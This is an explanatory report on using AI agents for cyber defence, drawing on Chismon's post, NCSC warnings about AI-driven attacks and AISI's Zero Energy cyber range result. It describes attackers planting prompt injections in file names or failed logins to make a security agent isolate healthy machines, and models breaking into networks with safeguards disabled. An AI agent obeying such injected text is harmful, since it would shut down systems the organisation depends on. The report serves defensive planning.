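Chismon begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Attacking suits an agent because it can easily tell whether a break-in has worked, and can keep trying until one does. Defence often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after a company changes its firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or perhaps nobody was attacking.

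Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems that the business needs. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN (the secure connection staff use to work remotely) and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. If a defensive mistake shuts down the company's IT, he writes, some board members will think it hardly better than an attack, except that they will know whom to blame.

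An attacker would be very happy with an agent that fails 99% of the time, because over 1,000 actions it still gets in ten times. A defender's agent that is right 99% of the time would make ten mistakes on a live network over the same number of actions, and the defender might switch it off.

Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it, and that agentic defence isn't ready for organisations to rely on. He still advises them to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports about new threats for human analysts, and to judge any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Meanwhile, they should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

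### An invented example: isolating a suspect computer

In this invented example, a company has 200 staff and a security agent that reads its logs. At two in the morning, a clerk's laptop starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The agent could isolate the laptop by cutting it off from everything except the security team's tools. It could do the same to the server that handles customers' orders if that were the machine behaving oddly. Chismon's five tests give different results for the two machines.

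| Test | Clerk's laptop | Order server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: who the action affects | One person | 200 staff and every customer |
| Impact of a mistake | Half an hour of one person's work | No orders until someone reconnects it |
| Criticality of the machine | Low | High |
| Predictability of the result | High | Lower, because other programs depend on it |
| Reversibility | Easy | Easy to reconnect, but some customers may have gone elsewhere |

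If the agent suspects 20 laptops a month and is right about one, staff would lose 9.5 hours of work in total to the 19 mistakes. They could lose 100 hours to a single mistake about the order server, even if someone reconnected it within half an hour.

Waiting also gives intruders time to act. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters, and an alert that nobody saw over a weekend would give an intruder 64 hours.

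The approval step should therefore come at different points for different machines. The agent can search the logs and look for the same traffic elsewhere without approval. It can also isolate a laptop, then notify the person on duty, who can reverse the decision. It should get approval before isolating the order server, so the company needs someone on call overnight. A person should also approve wiping any machine, because that destroys evidence and perhaps the clerk's only copy of a file.

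The company should enforce these limits through the permissions on the agent's account, since a security agent reads text that attackers can influence. An intruder could put a prompt injection in a file name or a failed login, or make healthy laptops look infected so that the agent isolates them and shuts down the office. A limit of five isolations an hour, for example, would reduce the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real outbreak until someone raised it.

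### The attacks of autumn 2026

When Chismon's post appeared, the case for urgency was still based largely on forecasts. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed within about two months. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) said that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Developers built these frameworks for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack it and report what they find.

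Attackers pair the frameworks with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents try one weakness after another on an organisation's internet-connected systems. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers access they could use later, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

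The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but the speed, cost and thoroughness of the search had changed. An agent may take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

It added that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This weakens the case for rushing into agentic defence. A firm with an unpatched server on the internet would gain more from patching it than from buying an agent to watch it. But the basics have to be complete, because an attacker's agent that tries every way in will find any that was left unsecured.

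The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point when launching the agency's annual review. He said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses at scale, including those that organisations had previously tolerated. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from the same month, warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The two-year timeframe is a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than the attacks the agency had already seen.

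### AISI's hardest simulated network

A week later, on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest cyber range AISI had built, which is evidence that the basics may not always be enough.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find on earlier ranges, but on this one the models had to find their own.

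Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, 100 such break-ins would cost an attacker $16,800. AISI also saw both Astra models do original security research, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to finish a much easier range, a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

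Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. A setup error gave the models more internal access than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without login credentials. The range was smaller than most companies' networks and had automated defences but no security team. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once somebody noticed them.

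Safeguards make a real difference to the public version. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk.

Refusals will matter less once open models catch up, because people who run a model on their own computers can often remove its safeguards. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day as AISI's result, the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that this forecast is based on AISI's reporting that open models trail the best models by four to six months.

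The NCSC did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of official standards such as Cyber Essentials, the government-backed scheme for basic security. It told organisations to:

- remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them;
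- patch the remaining internet-facing systems within hours instead of days;
- watch those systems continuously, and be able to isolate and recover them;
- review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

### Whether the August advice gets in the way

The August advice is mostly consistent with the call for defensive agents. Under the August advice, an organisation should set an agent's freedom by the harm a mistake could do, and Chismon's five tests are a more detailed way to do that for security work. The August controls also make it easier to use a defensive agent sooner. The company in the example can let its agent isolate laptops at night because the agent has narrow permissions and a person can reverse its actions.

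A security agent is most useful if it can read every log and disconnect any machine, but that access also lets it do enormous damage if it makes a mistake or is compromised. One remedy is to let the agent read everything but change nothing. It could only send a machine's name to a separate program, which would apply fixed rules about which machines to disconnect. An attacker who fooled the agent could still get a laptop disconnected, but the rules would protect the order server.

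Speed is the harder problem. The NCSC wants patches installed within hours, but Chismon warns that a bad patch can take down the VPN and wants a person to weigh each action. A small IT team may not be able to review each patch and still meet that deadline. An agent could help by installing the patch on a copy of the system, running the usual checks and giving the results to the person who decides whether to go ahead. That person would then need only minutes to decide, although a copy never behaves exactly like the live system.

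The harm caused by delay is therefore a good reason to start using agents now to find weaknesses, read logs and test patches. It is a much weaker reason to let them change important systems unsupervised, since most of the autumn's attacks succeeded through faults that organisations could have fixed without agents. The Zero Energy result strengthens the case for automating some responses. That network had decent defences but nobody monitoring it, which is also true of many companies at weekends, and the median break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished by Saturday morning.

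The NCSC is already developing Cyber Shield with DSIT. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* adds that the programme would offer approved AI tools and processes for organisations across the country to adopt. That could help small firms that cannot test a security agent themselves, but a fault in an approved tool would affect everyone who used it. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and the NCSC has promised a research agenda on the problem.
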